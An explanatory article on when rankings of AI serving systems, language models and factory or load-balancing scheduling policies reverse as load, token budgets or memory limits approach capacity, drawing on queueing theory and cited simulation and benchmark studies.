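# When the ranking of AI systems reverses near capacity

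## What does it mean for a ranking to reverse near capacity?

A rank reversal occurs when system A beats system B under one condition and B beats A under another, each time by more than the measurement error. This matters because evaluators usually rank AI systems under one set of conditions, often easy ones, such as a generous limit on answer length and an otherwise idle server. The people who pick a system from that ranking may then run it with thousands of simultaneous users or too little memory. If the order changes between the test and actual use, they have picked the wrong system. Factory-scheduling researchers have studied the same problem for decades, because the best rule for choosing a machine's next job can change between moderate and heavy load.

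An operating condition is a setting under which someone tests or uses a system, such as the request rate, deadline, memory limit or limit on tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The operating range is the set of operating conditions that users expect a system to meet. A crossover point is an operating condition at which two systems perform equally and beyond which their ranking reverses.

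### Load, capacity and utilisation

Load is the work that arrives at a system. For a server, it is a rate, λ, in requests per second. Capacity, μ, is the highest rate of work the system can sustain without an ever-growing backlog. Utilisation is ρ = λ/μ, so a server that receives 8 requests a second and can finish 10 has a utilisation of 80%. A system is saturated when ρ approaches or exceeds 1.

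Average utilisation can hide saturation. In *The USE Method*, a checklist for diagnosing slow servers, Gregg describes a customer whose monitoring tools never showed processor utilisation above 80%. The tools reported five-minute averages, and within those five minutes the processors hit 100% for seconds at a time, long enough for work to queue.

Capacity usually has to be measured. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, compared vLLM and SGLang, two serving engines (software that runs a language model on hardware and answers many requests at once). They took an engine's capacity to be the largest load it could keep pace with, meaning that it completed at least 97% of the load they offered. In one diagnostic run on a single graphics processor, they sent vLLM 6.0 requests a second. It completed 1.56 a second, and the queue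 reached 230 requests. Beyond capacity, the average delay does not settle but rises with the length of the test.

### Why delay climbs before capacity

The simplest mathematical queue has one server, which takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and the time each one needs also varies at random (technically, arrivals follow a Poisson process and service times an exponential distribution). On average ρ/(1 − ρ) requests are then in the system. By Little's law, a general result about queues, that number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends there. Dividing by λ gives

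mean time in system = 1/(μ − λ)

which includes both the waiting and the service itself. Take a server with μ = 10, which needs a tenth of a second for an average request. At 50% utilisation the mean time is 0.2 seconds, at 90% it is 1 second, and at 99% it is 10 seconds.

Even when a server can keep up on average, requests wait because random arrivals come in clumps and the server cannot use idle time to work on requests that have not arrived. The closer ρ is to 1, the less spare capacity the server has to clear one clump before the next.

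Real language-model servers show the same climb. In the random-arrival tests in *LLMRunner* (2026), response time for medium-length prompts rose sharply above about 53 requests a second. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) instead varied the number of simultaneous users. It measured time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, including any time in the queue. The median was 91 milliseconds with 200 users, 12,068 with 500 and 18,542 with 1,000.

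The formula gives the shape of these curves, but its exact numbers are unreliable. Language-model servers work on many requests at once, and users often wait for one answer before sending the next request, so requests arrive less often when the server is slow. Anwar and Keshvadi saw this in simulated teams of AI agents, whose later requests depended on earlier answers. A simple queue model overestimated the delay by a factor of 1.6 on average.

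### Two systems that change places

Suppose system A has a capacity of 10 requests a second and no other delay, so its mean time is 1/(10 − λ). System B has a capacity of 12, but each request also has a fixed delay of 0.1 seconds, perhaps because the server is far away, so B's mean time is 0.1 + 1/(12 − λ).

| Requests per second | Utilisation of A | Mean time, A | Utilisation of B | Mean time, B |
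|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.125 s | 17% | 0.200 s |
| 5 | 50% | 0.200 s | 42% | 0.243 s |
| 8 | 80% | 0.500 s | 67% | 0.350 s |
| 9 | 90% | 1.000 s | 75% | 0.433 s |

At light load there is hardly any queue, so A is faster because B has a fixed delay. As load grows, the time spent queueing far exceeds that delay, and B's spare capacity makes it the faster system. The two expressions are equal at about 6.4 requests a second, where both systems take 0.28 seconds. That is only 64% of A's capacity, so a reversal "near capacity" can begin well below it.

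The crossover point also depends on what the evaluator measures. The 95th percentile is the delay that only one request in twenty exceeds. In this model, the queueing part of the delay is about three times as long at that percentile as it is on average, while B's fixed delay stays at 0.1 seconds, so the 95th-percentile curves cross at about 3.2 requests a second. At 5 requests a second, A therefore has the lower average delay, but B has the lower 95th-percentile delay.

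The ranking also depends on whether the evaluator gives both systems the same stream of requests or loads each to the same fraction of its own capacity. With both at 80% utilisation, A is still slightly ahead (0.500 seconds against 0.517), and the order reverses only at about 83%. An operator with a given number of customers to serve needs the comparison at equal request rates.

Ali-Eldin, Wang and Shenoy (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of the Edge*, measured a real pair of this kind with an image-recognition service. They compared five small sites, each with one server and 1 millisecond from its users, with a cloud data centre about 25 milliseconds away, where five identical servers shared the whole load. Each server reached its limit at about 13 requests a second. The nearby sites were faster at light load, but the cloud became faster at 8 requests a second per server, or 61% utilisation. With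 a cloud about 54 milliseconds away, the crossover for the mean rose to 11 requests a second, while the crossover for the 95th percentile came earlier, at 8, as in the worked example.

A trade-off between fixed delay and capacity is only one reason performance curves cross, and they can cross as conditions other than load change. In *To Offload or Not To Offload*, Ng, Irwin and colleagues (2025) used queueing formulas to compare processing on a small device with sending the work to a nearby server, and applied the single-queue formula above to language-model requests. Their predictions of delay were off by 2.2% on average. In one set of comparisons, the ranking depended on network speed. Sending the work to the server was faster from 5 megabits a second for a slow device and from 15 for a faster one.

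### What counts as a reversal

Load changes nearly every score, and many of those changes leave the ranking alone. Say that A completes 90% of its tasks at light load and B completes 80%, and that differences under 3 percentage points are within the measurement error. Heavy load might then produce any of these results:

| Change under heavy load | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores fall | 60% | 50% | A |
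| The gap widens | 70% | 30% | A |
| The gap shrinks to a tie | 51% | 50% | neither |
| Rank reversal | 40% | 55% | B |

In *The Evaluation Substrate Matters* (2026), for example, doubling the load cut the share of completed jobs by 32 to 40 percentage points in each of five serving set-ups. This is strong evidence that higher load reduces completion, but it is no evidence of a reversal because the comparison does not statistically distinguish any set-up from the others.

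A widening gap is easier to mistake for a reversal, because a small difference in capacity produces a large difference in response time near saturation. Suppose one server can handle 10 requests a second and another 10.5. At 2 requests a second, their mean response times differ by 6%; at 9.9, they are 10 seconds and 1.7 seconds. The second server is faster throughout. Anwar and Keshvadi found no significant difference between the median times to first token of vLLM and SGLang at their two lowest request rates, but near saturation vLLM's median was 36.4 times SGLang's. The ranking didn't reverse, because the two systems were tied at light load.

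*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) reports both a true reversal and a tie. The study varied the token budget, which is the largest number of tokens a model may generate for one answer. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with 256 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored 92.3% and no other model scored above 80.2%. Both leads are far larger than chance would produce, so this is a reversal. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 40.9% to 27.8% with 1,024 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B led by 51.0% to 50.0% with 4,096 tokens. A leaderboard would now put GPT-OSS 20B first, but its lead is two questions, so the data support only a tie.

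Medical statisticians draw this distinction because doctors also have to choose between two options for different groups. Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015) explain in *Quint* that in a qualitative interaction, treatment A is better for some patients and treatment B is better for others. In a quantitative interaction, the same treatment is better for everyone and only the size of its advantage varies, so everyone should get it.

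Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, add that changing the measurement scale can remove a quantitative interaction but never a qualitative one. Suppose A fails on 10% of tasks and B on 20% at light load, and that these rates rise to 30% and 40% at heavy load. The gap stays at 10 percentage points, but B goes from failing twice as often as A to failing a third more often. Whether load reduced A's advantage therefore depends on the scale, but A leads at both loads on either scale.

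Let d₁ be A's score minus B's under one operating condition, and d₂ the same difference under another. The null hypothesis is that d₁ and d₂ have the same sign, and the alternative is that they have opposite signs. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* gives the null hypothesis in this form for two groups of patients. Showing a reversal requires d₁ and d₂ to have opposite signs and each to exceed its own measurement error in magnitude. Showing that d₁ and d₂ differ is not enough, because they also differ when the same system leads under both conditions but by a wider gap in one.

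Both differences must concern the same two systems and the same measure. Near saturation, for example, SGLang delivered its first token much sooner than vLLM but produced later tokens 24% more slowly. This is a trade-off between two measures at one load, not a reversal. Both systems should also face the same tasks or the same stream of requests. This paired comparison removes a good deal of noise. When Anwar and Keshvadi varied how much text their prompts had in common, an unpaired test detected a difference between the engines at one of five settings, while a paired test of the same runs detected a difference at four.

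A jump in one system's score, however large, does not show that a ranking has reversed. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the test organiser's harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. To learn whether the harness changes the ranking, someone has to run a rival model with both harnesses.

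### A saturated server and a saturated benchmark

AI researchers also use "saturation" in a sense unrelated to load. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the evaluator can no longer tell the top models apart statistically and their scores approach the highest level anyone has observed. The paper reports this in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. "Near its ceiling" is a safer name for that state, because a benchmark in it shrinks real differences until they disappear, while a server near capacity exaggerates small ones.

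On GSM8K, the first and second models in Guedes de Souza and Panisson's experiment were 3 points apart with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 14 points apart with a limit of 256. The tighter limit had lowered the scores away from the ceiling. An evaluator who sees a clear leader emerge under a tight limit should therefore check whether the models were really tied under the generous limit or the test was just too easy to separate them.

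### Load without a queue

AI evaluations have several analogues of load, including the token budget, time limit, available memory, number of simultaneous requests and input length. Only some of these involve a queue, so a result from queueing theory or from a factory may not carry over, and evaluators have to check each condition separately. Gregg distinguishes resources that take requests, where the requests can queue, from resources that fill up, such as memory capacity.

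Under a token budget, one model answers one question, and the software cuts off (truncates) any answer that runs past the budget. With 4,096 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, the software truncated 59.7% of answers from Qwen-3 32B and 0.5% of those from LLaMA-3.3 70B. There is no queue and no arrival rate, so ρ has no meaning and 1/(μ − λ) does not apply. The rankings still reversed on GSM8K, but the explanation has to come from how many tokens each model needs and how it uses them.

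A memory limit can make requests queue, or it can constrain a single agent directly. The graphics processor in Anwar and Keshvadi's experiment had at most about 8 gigabytes left after loading the model, and a prompt of 4,096 tokens occupies half a gigabyte. By their calculation, at most 15 such requests fit at once, so a sixteenth has to wait. If 90% of every prompt is the same text and the engine stores it once, 139 fit. When a single agent runs out of memory on its own machine, no other requests are waiting, and the agent either fails or continues with less memory.

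Longer inputs take up more of a shared server's memory and processing time, which lowers its capacity, but they may make the task harder even when a model has the server to itself. A 60-second limit on a dedicated machine tests only how much the system can do in that time, while on a shared server the limit also includes time spent waiting behind other people's requests, so the ranking may depend on how busy the server is.

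## What did factory studies find about scheduling rules at light and heavy load?

Some scheduling rules change rank between moderate and heavy load, at least in simulated factories. The clearest cases come from plants that are short of two resources at once and from rules that a computer evolved at a single load. But four standard rules, ranked by the average time jobs spend in the factory, keep the same order at 80% and 95% utilisation. Some reversals come from the choice of measure or from tighter due dates, with no change in load.

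### The simulated job shop

A job shop is a factory in which each job visits several machines in its own order. Jobs queue at every machine, so load and utilisation mean the same as they do in queueing theory. When a machine becomes free, a dispatching rule assigns a priority to each waiting job, and the machine takes the job with the highest priority.

Hildebrandt, Heger and Scholz-Reiter (2010), in *Towards Improved Dispatching Rules for Complex Shop Floor Scenarios*, used a typical design. Their simulated shop had ten machines, every job got a random route, and each operation (one job's turn on one machine) lasted between 1 and 49 time units. Jobs arrived at random, with the average gap between arrivals set to give 80% or 95% utilisation. The shop started empty, so they ignored the first 500 jobs and measured the next 2,000. New jobs kept arriving until the last of those 2,000 had left,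 because stopping earlier would have dropped the jobs still in queues. They ran each set-up 200 times with different random numbers.

Four simple rules recur throughout this research:

| Rule | Waiting job that goes first |
|---|---|
| First come, first served (FCFS) | the one that joined this machine's queue first |
| Shortest processing time (SPT) | the one whose next operation is shortest |
| Earliest due date (EDD) | the one with the earliest due date |
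| Minimum slack | the one with the least time to spare |

A job's slack is the time left until its due date minus the processing time it still needs. A job due in 10 hours that needs 7 more hours of processing has 3 hours of slack.

Flow time is the time from a job's arrival to its completion. Tardiness is how long after its due date a job finishes, or zero if it finishes on time. Mean tardiness is the average over all jobs. The share of jobs late counts a job that is a minute late the same as one that is a month late.

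### A reversal by hand

The ranking of scheduling rules can reverse even with one machine. Each job is written as (processing time, due date) in hours, and all the jobs are waiting at the start.

At light load there are two jobs. One takes one hour and is due at hour 10, and the other takes four hours and is due at hour 4. The earliest-due-date rule (EDD) runs the four-hour job first, so the jobs finish at hours 4 and 5, both on time. The shortest-processing-time rule (SPT) runs the one-hour job first, so the four-hour job finishes at hour 5, an hour late.

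At heavy load there are four jobs, (6,5), (1,6), (1,7) and (1,8). They need nine hours of work in total, and all are due by hour 8. Under EDD the six-hour job goes first, and the jobs finish at hours 6, 7, 8 and 9, each an hour late. Under SPT the three short jobs finish at hours 1, 2 and 3, and only the six-hour job is late, by four hours.

| Measure | Light load, EDD | Light load, SPT | Heavy load, EDD | Heavy load, SPT |
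|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs late | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mean tardiness | 0 h | 0.5 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Maximum tardiness | 0 h | 1 h | 1 h | 4 h |
| Mean flow time | 4.5 h | 3 h | 7.5 h | 3.75 h |

At heavy load, the job (6,5) cannot meet its due date even if it goes first. EDD still puts it first, so three jobs that could have been on time finish late. Minimum slack gives the same order as EDD in both cases, so it has the same problem.

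The ranking of SPT and EDD reverses only on the share of jobs that are late. On mean tardiness, EDD's lead shrinks to a tie. The ranking can't reverse on the other two measures here, because when a single machine has all its jobs waiting at the start, SPT always gives the lowest mean flow time and EDD always gives the lowest maximum tardiness. Neither result is guaranteed in a shop with many machines and continuing arrivals, so researchers have to compare the rules there by simulation.

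### Studies that varied the load

Elvers and Taube (1983), in *Time completion for various dispatching rules in job shops*, compared rules at several utilisation levels, mainly by the share of jobs finished on time, which is the measure on which the ranking reverses in the hand-worked example. They concluded that the ranking "varies significantly with shop utilization levels". SPT and minimum slack both need processing times in advance, and Elvers and Taube also checked the usual simulation assumption that the scheduler knows these times exactly. In most cases, that assumption seemed unlikely to weaken a study's conclusions.

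Gray and Hoesada (1991) found in a simulation that the rule with the lowest average lateness changed as the load moved towards or away from capacity. They therefore proposed that a shop use both SPT and minimum slack, in a ratio that depends on its current level of sales.

That ratio should depend on a factory's costs as well as its load, so two factories at the same utilisation could rightly choose different rules. Jones, in *An Economic Evaluation of Job Shop Dispatching Rules* (1973), had already found that SPT is better for keeping machines busy and minimum slack is better for meeting delivery promises. He plotted four costs (long promised delivery times, missed promises, idle resources and inventory) against the amount of unfinished work in the shop and the tightness of the promises, and worked out what kind of cost structure makes minimum slack the better rule.

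*Analysis and Comparison of Dispatching Rule-Based Scheduling* (2009), by Scholz-Reiter, Heger and Hildebrandt, is the best source for reversals between a specific pair of rules at a specific utilisation. They simulated a simplified semiconductor plant with five machines, where each job goes through six steps and returns to machines it has already visited. Operators load and unload the machines, so the plant needs two rules. One decides which job a machine takes next, and the other decides which machine an operator serves when several are waiting.

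The study tested 72 combinations of rules with the scarcest resource at 70%, 80% and 90% utilisation. Each result is an average of 20 runs of ten simulated years, excluding the first year of each run. Every combination was run with the same random numbers, so the comparison is paired. The table gives mean flow time as a multiple of the 445 minutes of processing that each job needs. In all four rows, the machines take the job that entered the factory first.

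| Operators | Whom the operators serve first | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | the shortest loading or unloading task | 1.54 | 2.00 | backlog keeps growing |
| Two | the machine with the longest queue | 1.66 | 2.35 | 6.56 |
| One | the shortest whole operation (SPT) | 1.92 | 2.68 | 7.26 |
| One | the first machine to call (FCFS) | 1.99 | 2.69 | 5.15 |

With two operators, machines and operators are about equally scarce. Serving the shortest task was the best of all 72 combinations at 70% and 80% load, but at 90% jobs arrived faster than they left. The plant could carry the higher load when operators served the longest queue because, according to the study, this rule sends them to the busiest machines. So the rule helps determine capacity. The experimenters calculated the 90% figure from machine and operator times alone, and a plant can't sustain that much work if its operators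 are often in the wrong place.

This reversal depends on how the operators break ties, so it is less solid than the table suggests. The two rules change places under first-come tie-breaking, which the table uses, and also when ties go to the oldest job in the factory. When ties are broken at random, the shortest-task rule stays ahead at 90%, with 9.77 against 14.65. At 70%, the choice of tie-breaker changed neither rule's result by more than 0.04.

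The comparison is clearer in the one-operator plant, where both rules keep up with the work at every load. SPT leads slightly at 70%, ties at 80% and is far behind at 90%. The study gives no error margins, but each result at 70% comes from roughly 300,000 simulated jobs, so SPT's 4% lead is unlikely to be chance. A plausible reason SPT falls so far behind at 90% is that it ranks requests by the length of the whole operation, most of which doesn't need the operator. The shortest-task rule, which counts only the operator's work, beats both rules at all three loads.

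*EvoDR* (Qiu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one setting, EDD did worse than one rival rule at light load and better at heavy load, the opposite of what happened with the hand-worked jobs. The study simulated a plant that makes parts and assembles them into products, where an order is complete only when all its products are. It varied a load factor that sets how often orders arrive. This factor is not a utilisation, so the results don't show at what utilisation the ranking reversed. The rival rule favoured the job with the most operations left and the machine that could do it fastest. In a small plant with 50 arriving orders, total tardiness at a load factor of 1 was 4,081 under EDD and 2,913 under the rival. At 2 they were within 1% of each other, and at 4 total tardiness was 30,323 under EDD and 37,852 under the rival. In the same plant with 20 arriving orders, EDD did better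 at both the lowest and the highest load.

Here EDD does better than the other rule at heavy load, whereas in the example worked by hand it did better at light load. The two comparisons use different measures and compare EDD with different rules, and neither supports a general rule such as "use due dates when the shop is quiet". These averages also come without error margins, though the gaps are large. EDD has 40% more tardiness than the other rule at the lightest load, and the other rule has 25% more than EDD at the heaviest.

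### Cases where one rule wins at every load

On flow time in an ordinary job shop, load mostly widens the gaps. These are the mean flow times that Hildebrandt and colleagues found when every job had to visit all ten machines:

| Job that goes first | 80% utilisation | 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest next operation (SPT) | 619 | 1,377 |
| Least work waiting at its next machine | 684 | 1,554 |
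| Longest time in the factory | 792 | 1,879 |
| First in this queue (FCFS) | 823 | 2,292 |

The order is the same in both columns, and every gap is several times its standard error. SPT's lead over FCFS grows from 203 time units to 915. The order in the semiconductor plant also stays the same as load changes, provided the model leaves out the operators. Favouring the job that has been in the factory longest beats SPT on flow time, and SPT beats FCFS, at 70%, 80% and 90% load.

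*Optimisation of Job Scheduling in Job Shops Using Simulation Modelling* (Idris, Adeboye and colleagues, 2026) is weaker evidence for SPT than it seems, because all three loads it tested exceed the shop's capacity. Even at the "low" load, 24 jobs arrive each day and the shop finishes about 15 a day under FCFS. SPT did best at low, medium and high load, with about 4% of jobs late each time, while FCFS and EDD had between 80% and 94% late. But these averages include only jobs that finished within the 30 simulated days. At the highest load, SPT completed 900 of roughly 2,400 jobs, and the long jobs still at the back of the queue weren't counted. Taking the longest job first, the opposite of SPT, had only 12% late by this count, although it completed just 237 jobs. The experiment shows that SPT gets more jobs out of an overloaded shop, but it can't show which rule is best in a busy shop that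 keeps up with its orders.

Other rules perform well across loads because their behaviour changes as the queue grows. In *Job shop scheduling with modified due dates* (1983), Baker and Kanet gave each job a modified due date, which is either its original due date or the earliest time the work could finish, whichever is later. The job with the earliest modified date goes first. They tested this over a range of due-date tightness at two utilisation levels, and the version that sets a date for each operation compared very favourably with other prominent rules on mean tardiness.

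The hand-worked jobs show why it might. At light load the modified dates are 4 and 10, the same as the originals, so the rule follows EDD and nothing is late. At heavy load the job (6,5) cannot finish before hour 6, so its date becomes 6 and it ties with (1,6). If ties go to the shorter job, (1,6) runs first. An hour later the long job's date has moved to 7 and it ties with (1,7), and an hour after that it ties with (1,8). The long job runs last, as under SPT, and is the only late job, so the rule matches the better of the two simple rules at both loads.

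Vepsalainen and Morton reached a similar result in *Priority Rules for Job Shops with Weighted Tardiness Costs* (1987). Their rules use an estimate of a job's remaining time in the shop to determine whether its slack is adequate. Under a variety of load conditions, these rules outperformed competing rules on weighted tardiness, which counts delays to important jobs more heavily, and they also did well on the number of late jobs. *Using dispatching rules for job shop scheduling with due date-based objectives*, Chiang and Fu's survey of eighteen rules, mentions a rule by Raghu and colleagues (1993) that adapts to load more explicitly, by shifting weight between processing times and due dates according to the shop's utilisation. These findings don't contradict the reversals between simpler rules, because the rules here adapt to the conditions that cause those reversals.

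### Reversals without a change in load

*A comparative study of some priority dispatching rules under different shop loads* (Waikar, Sarker and Lal, 1995) ranked ten rules on six criteria at light, medium and heavy load. SPT and a rule that favours the job with the least work remaining did well on criteria related to processing time. The most striking reversal was between two measures rather than between loads, as the rules that did well on average tardiness did poorly on the share of jobs late. A manager could face that conflict at any load. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) found the same kind of conflict in a model of a semiconductor plant. The critical-ratio rule, which divides the time left until the due date by the processing time still needed, gave the lowest tardiness, but first come, first served completed slightly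 more wafers.

Changing the due dates can also reverse the ranking, even when the work stays the same. If each of the four heavy-load jobs in the hand-worked example is due one hour later, EDD finishes all four on time and SPT still finishes one late. According to Chiang and Fu, earlier experiments found SPT good at keeping down the share of late jobs, especially when utilisation is high or due dates are tight. Either condition leaves jobs with too little time, so an experiment that raises the load and tightens due dates together can't show which change altered the ranking.

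Which rule performs better can also depend on how arrival gaps and processing times are distributed. Hildebrandt and colleagues compared SPT with a hand-built rule that adds twice a job's current processing time, its next processing time and the work waiting at its next machine, and favours the job with the lowest total. SPT's flow time was on average 7% higher than this benchmark's. When they changed the distributions but kept the averages, and therefore the utilisation, the same, SPT's flow time was 4% lower than the benchmark's.

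### Evolved and learned rules

Genetic programming builds dispatching rules automatically. It generates random formulas from quantities such as processing time and queue length, tests each one in a simulated factory, and recombines the best over many generations. Because it selects formulas by how well they perform in that simulation, the kind of rule it produces may depend on the simulated factory's load.

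In *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They evolved rules at five utilisation levels, 30 times at each, and tried every set of rules at every level. Several machines in their shop can do the same operation, so each rule has one part that chooses the machine and another that chooses the job. The figures are mean weighted tardiness, where lower is better.

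| Utilisation in the test | Evolved at 50% | Evolved at 85% | Evolved at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.8 | 79.3 | 105.5 |
| 75% | 258.6 | 239.3 | 274.9 |
| 85% | 428.6 | 380.9 | 416.7 |
| 95% | 827.5 | 677.0 | 700.0 |
| 99% | 1,211.0 | 929.4 | 933.2 |

Rules evolved at 50% utilisation did significantly better at 50% than rules evolved at 95%, and significantly worse at 95%. The averages cross somewhere between 75% and 85%. Because the differences are significant in both directions, this is the best-supported reversal of the group, but it is between averages of 30 rules. At 50% utilisation, the rules evolved at 95% varied widely (a standard deviation of 33, against 4 for the rules evolved at 50%), so some of them were probably fine there.

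To find out why, the experimenters recorded how much work was waiting at a machine each time its next job was chosen. The distributions for 50% and 99% utilisation overlapped by only 9%, while those for neighbouring levels such as 95% and 99% overlapped by 70% to 80%. Formulas evolved at low utilisation are rarely tested on long queues, so the ones that handle long queues badly are not eliminated.

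The middle column is the useful one for choosing a single training load, because rules evolved at 85% were not significantly worse at any load than the rules evolved for that load. It is unclear whether 85% would do as well in a different shop, because rankings also reversed at a fixed load in the same experiments. On tight due dates, rules evolved with tight dates scored 484 and rules evolved with loose dates scored 772. On loose dates the order reversed, with scores of 57 and 33 respectively.

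Evolving rules on a mixture of loads also avoids the problem. Hildebrandt and colleagues scored every candidate at both 80% and 95% load. One of the resulting rules had a mean flow time of 589 at 80% and 1,152 at 95%, compared with 612 and 1,273 for the hand-built benchmark. Their evolved rules also beat the benchmark with 50 machines instead of 10, and under the altered distributions that had improved SPT's performance.

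They also tried some older evolved rules, which Tay and Ho had reported as better than SPT on flow time. In the steadily running shop, these rules had flow times 37% to 41% above the benchmark, while SPT was 7% above it. Tay and Ho had evolved them on short problems in which all the jobs arrived almost at once, so the rules had probably never been evolved on a shop in steady operation. Load may not fully explain the difference, because Tay and Ho also optimised for several goals together and assigned jobs to machines differently.

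EvoDR replaces the random formulas with a language model that writes the rules as code, while a second model comments on their weaknesses. Averaged over 24 combinations of plant, order numbers and load, it had the lowest tardiness of any method Qiu and colleagues tested on them. In one plant, its ranking against the hand-written rules seems to reverse with load. At the lightest load, a simple first-come rule that used the fastest available machine scored 1,699 and EvoDR scored 1,814. At the heaviest load, EvoDR scored 22,109 and every hand-written rule scored above 31,000. But EvoDR wrote a new rule for each of the 24 combinations, so the result is evidence about the design method and doesn't show whether a rule written for one load keeps its rank at another. Writing a rule costs about 19 US cents, so a factory could keep one for each load and switch between them, much as Gray and Hoesada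 suggested for SPT and minimum slack.

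## Why do performance curves cross near capacity?

Two performance curves cross when each system has an advantage the other lacks and load changes how much those advantages matter. In queueing theory, this can happen in several ways. A policy (any rule that chooses actions, such as a dispatching rule) may rely on information that runs out as the system fills up. Another may keep a busy system stable but handle an overloaded one badly, or waste capacity and fall behind at a load its rival can still carry. There are also policies that no rival can overtake, though only for particular goals.

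### A signal that disappears under load

A large service has many servers, each with its own queue, and a dispatcher, which is software that assigns each request to a server when it arrives. Sending every request to the shortest queue works well, but the dispatcher then has to ask all the servers for their queue lengths each time. Two cheaper policies are common:

- **Join-the-idle-queue.** A server sends the dispatcher a message when it becomes idle. The dispatcher sends each request to a server on its list of idle ones, or to a random server if the list is empty. This takes at most one message per request.
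- **Sampling two.** The dispatcher asks two randomly chosen servers for their queue lengths and sends the request to the shorter queue. This takes four messages.

van der Boor, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable load balancing in networked systems*, compare these policies when there are very many servers and the load stays fixed. Take 1,000 servers at 90% utilisation. On average 100 of them are idle, so under join-the-idle-queue the list is almost never empty and almost no request waits. Sampling two finds an idle server only if at least one of the two happens to be idle, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The other 81% of requests have to wait. With very many servers, the share of them holding at least i requests is ρ raised to the power 2ⁱ − 1. At 90% utilisation, that gives an average wait of 1.6 times the average service time. Choosing servers completely at random gives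 ρ/(1 − ρ), or 9 service times.

With ten servers at 99% utilisation, the average number of idle servers is 0.1, so the list of idle servers is usually empty and join-the-idle-queue assigns most requests at random. The longest queue is then as likely to get the next request as the shortest. Sampling two queues still favours the shorter ones. If all ten queues differ in length, the shortest gets 20% of requests and the longest gets none, because the other queue in the sample is always shorter. This difference matters most near capacity, where servers have little spare time to clear a long queue.

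Zhou, Wu and colleagues simulated both policies on ten identical servers in *Designing Low-Complexity Heavy-Traffic Delay-Optimal Load Balancing Schemes* (2017). The table gives mean response times in time slots, with 95% confidence intervals near and past the point where the policies' ranking reverses.

| Utilisation | Join-the-idle-queue | Sampling two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 11.5 |
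| 97% | 15.2 ± 0.4 | 19.5 ± 0.2 |
| 99% | 41.5 ± 0.8 | 31.5 ± 0.4 |
| 99.5% | 74.2 ± 3.5 | 44.1 ± 1.1 |

The ranking reverses between 97% and 99% utilisation. The message counts support the explanation. At 99% utilisation, the dispatcher received only one "idle" message for every six assignments, so at least five in six assignments were random.

With more servers, the list is empty less often. At 99% utilisation, there was one message for every two assignments with 50 servers, and two for every three with 100. Join-the-idle-queue stayed ahead at every load tested, up to 99.5% with 50 servers and 99.9% with 100, so a crossover point measured on a small cluster is a poor guide to a large one. With 100 servers, though, its lead shrank quickly. Sampling two took 2.8 times as long as join-the-idle-queue at 99.5% but only 1.3 times as long at 99.9%, so the curves may still cross closer to capacity.

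Variability in server speed moves the crossover point much further. When each of the ten servers could complete either no requests or ten in a time slot, the policies' ranking reversed between 70% and 90% utilisation. When every server worked at a constant rate with the same average speed, join-the-idle-queue was still ahead at 99.5%. An evaluator who tests with unnaturally regular requests could therefore miss a reversal that happens at quite ordinary loads.

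Zhou and colleagues also compared the separate servers with one imaginary server that has their combined speed and so can never leave capacity idle while requests wait. A policy is heavy-traffic optimal if its average number of requests, divided by that of the imaginary server, tends to 1 as ρ approaches 1. They proved that sampling two is heavy-traffic optimal with identical servers, but join-the-idle-queue isn't. The proof for join-the-idle-queue uses a case with two servers and highly variable arrivals.

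Zhou and colleagues repaired join-the-idle-queue with a version that lists every server whose queue is below a threshold, which rises as the queues grow. With ten servers and a threshold based on all their queues, this version tied with join-the-idle-queue at 50% utilisation. At 99%, its mean response time was 22.0 time slots, well below both policies in the table. Like the modified due dates in factory scheduling, it avoids the reversal by changing its behaviour with the load.

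### A policy that is stable but bad in overload

Above capacity, the backlog grows faster under some policies than under others. *Scheduling in a random environment* (Ayesta, Erausquin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of a policy that performs well when load is below capacity but is among the worst when load is above it.

The model is of a wireless transmitter that serves one user per time slot. Each user's connection varies randomly from slot to slot, and a better connection makes the download more likely to finish. Utilisation is the load as a share of what the transmitter could carry if it served users only when their connections were at their best. The table shows four of the five policies compared.

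| Policy | Who goes first | Stable up to | Extra users per 1,000 slots at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential Improvement | a user whose connection is at its best; ties go to the quickest to finish | 100% | 10 |
| Score-Based | the user whose connection is highest in its own usual range; ties are random | 100% | 40 |
| Relative Best | the user whose connection is best compared with its own average | 84% | 29 |
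| The cμ-rule | the user most likely to finish in this slot | 79% | 36 |

At stable loads, Score-Based did better than Relative Best and the cμ-rule. At 110% load, it tied with the fifth policy, Proportionally Best, for the worst result in the table.

When their connections are at their best, a fast user finishes in a given slot with probability 0.4 and a slow user with probability 0.1. At 110% load, 0.24 fast users and 0.05 slow users arrive per slot, or 0.29 in total. When the backlog is large, there is almost always a user of each type whose connection is at its best. Score-Based breaks these ties at random, so each type gets half the slots. It completes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 users per slot, and the backlog grows by 0.04 users per slot. Potential Improvement serves the fast users first. They need 60% of the slots, and the remaining 40% are enough to complete 0.04 slow users per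 slot, so the backlog grows by only 0.01 users per slot.

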